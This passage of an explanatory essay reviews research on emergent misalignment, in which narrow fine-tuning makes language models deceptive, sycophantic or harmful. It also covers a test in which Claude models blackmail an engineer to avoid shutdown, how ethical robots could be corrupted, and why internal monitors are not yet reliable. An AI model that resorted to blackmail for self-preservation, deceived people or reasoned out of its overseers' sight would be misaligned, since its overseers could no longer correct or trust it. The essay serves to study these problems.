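Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a finished model, is closer to the one-line edit. Betley and others found that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 6,000 examples were enough. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. The model had therefore probably generalised from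 something the examples implied about the purpose of writing such code.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, define this effect, called emergent misalignment, as an increase in bad behaviour, outside the subject of the training, that isn't caused by a loss of ability. They note that it has since been produced in many kinds of model, with data as varied as incorrect advice and unusual aesthetic preferences. Researchers still disagree about why it happens. Some think that fine-tuning strengthens a bad "persona" already latent in the model, while others point to the intent that the data imply or to the training process itself.

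The 2026 persona study supports the first explanation. Fine-tuning on four unrelated subjects drew on the same small set of directions in the model's internal activity, and these directions existed before the fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked them during training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Strengthening the directions in a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. In that model, at least, a small and separable part had a large effect on behaviour, although no programmer had put it there.

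Fine-tuning is much less precise than a minus sign, which reverses the ranking exactly every time. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind. Bad behaviour also varies from question to question, though this variation may be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

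The effect may also be less robust than these results suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but this apparent recovery largely disappeared when they controlled for answer length.

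*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports another attempt at repair, which partly succeeded. Fine-tuning on risky financial data had raised a large model's misaligned rate from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty as it answered. It scored higher on an honesty test than the original model, but its misaligned rate fell only to between 21% and 24%. By contrast, deleting the minus sign in the shell game would have completely restored the altruistic robot.

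### Does good training spread as well?

If narrow training can spread bad conduct, it might also spread good conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The tests used fictional scenarios in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The table shows how often, on average, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option after different kinds of further training. A token is a word or part of a word.

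| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Thousands of examples of correct behaviour made little difference on their own, but adding the reasons for that behaviour helped much more. Conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well with a small fraction of the tokens, even though the model did not face the dilemma itself.

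The model trained on the advice data also did better on a separate, automated audit of its conduct. Training on scenarios like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment on audits that the training had not targeted. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, in situations far from its training.

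Seven months later, another Anthropic team was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and found some that generalised well, and most of their experiments used smaller or older models. They also say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover.

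These results hint that bad conduct spreads from narrow training more readily than good conduct. If so, training could corrupt a robot that has learned to help more easily than it could undo the damage. The evidence is thin, because the studies used different models, amounts of data and definitions of misalignment. They also measured what language models wrote or did in fictional scenarios, not how robots moved around people.

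In the shell game, somebody had to decide to change the score, but a developer could also corrupt a model by accident. Fine-tuning it on badly chosen data could change how it treats people, and no line of code would show what had happened.

### Safeguards and their limits

Vanderelst and Winfield see no technical way to stop a dishonest manufacturer. They rely instead on manufacturers' fear of being found out and on standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. Both depend on somebody detecting the problem. The two researchers expect a manufacturer's changes to be much subtler than those in the shell game.

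The researchers recommend building robots without adjustable ethics settings, to protect the robots from their users. This gives up the freedom to put different ethics on the same robot, which they had earlier counted as an advantage of their design. It also prevents a user from correcting a wrong assumption about what she wants.

To protect against hackers, Vanderelst and Winfield suggest encrypting the ethical rules or making the robot authenticate them with a secure server. They admit that neither would stop the most determined attackers, who might steal the keys. The designer must also decide what the robot does when authentication fails. In the 2016 version of their paper, the robot stops working, which could leave a car stationary on a motorway. In the 2018 version, it carries on without its ethical rules, so a lost connection is enough to remove them.

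Authentication of the rules also leaves the robot's information unprotected, and false information can make an altruistic robot act like an aggressive one.

Another possible safeguard, which they do not discuss, is to limit the actions the robot can consider. In the worked shell-game trial, the altruistic robot never needs to point to the wrong button or walk to the correct one. Without those two actions, it can still point to the correct button or block the wrong one. The self-maximising robot would have no reason to move, and the aggressive robot could do nothing worse than stand still while the human made her own mistake. This safeguard works only if an intruder cannot also edit the list of actions. Few real actions are so easy to sort, since an arm that can steady someone, for example, can also push her.

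Engineering cannot guarantee that ethical robots are secure, so Vanderelst and Winfield call for regulation and legislation. They insist that people are always responsible for a robot's behaviour. When they wrote, proposals for responsible robotics had not led to binding codes for the field, although laws on weapons and product liability already covered some robots.

Authentication could confirm that a robot with a learned policy is running the version its maker released, but not that training taught that version to behave well. To find problems, makers have to test the policy in situations unlike its training and monitor it in use. Lindsey reports a growing concern that more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for people to check. His team is therefore building monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly, but says these monitors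 are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
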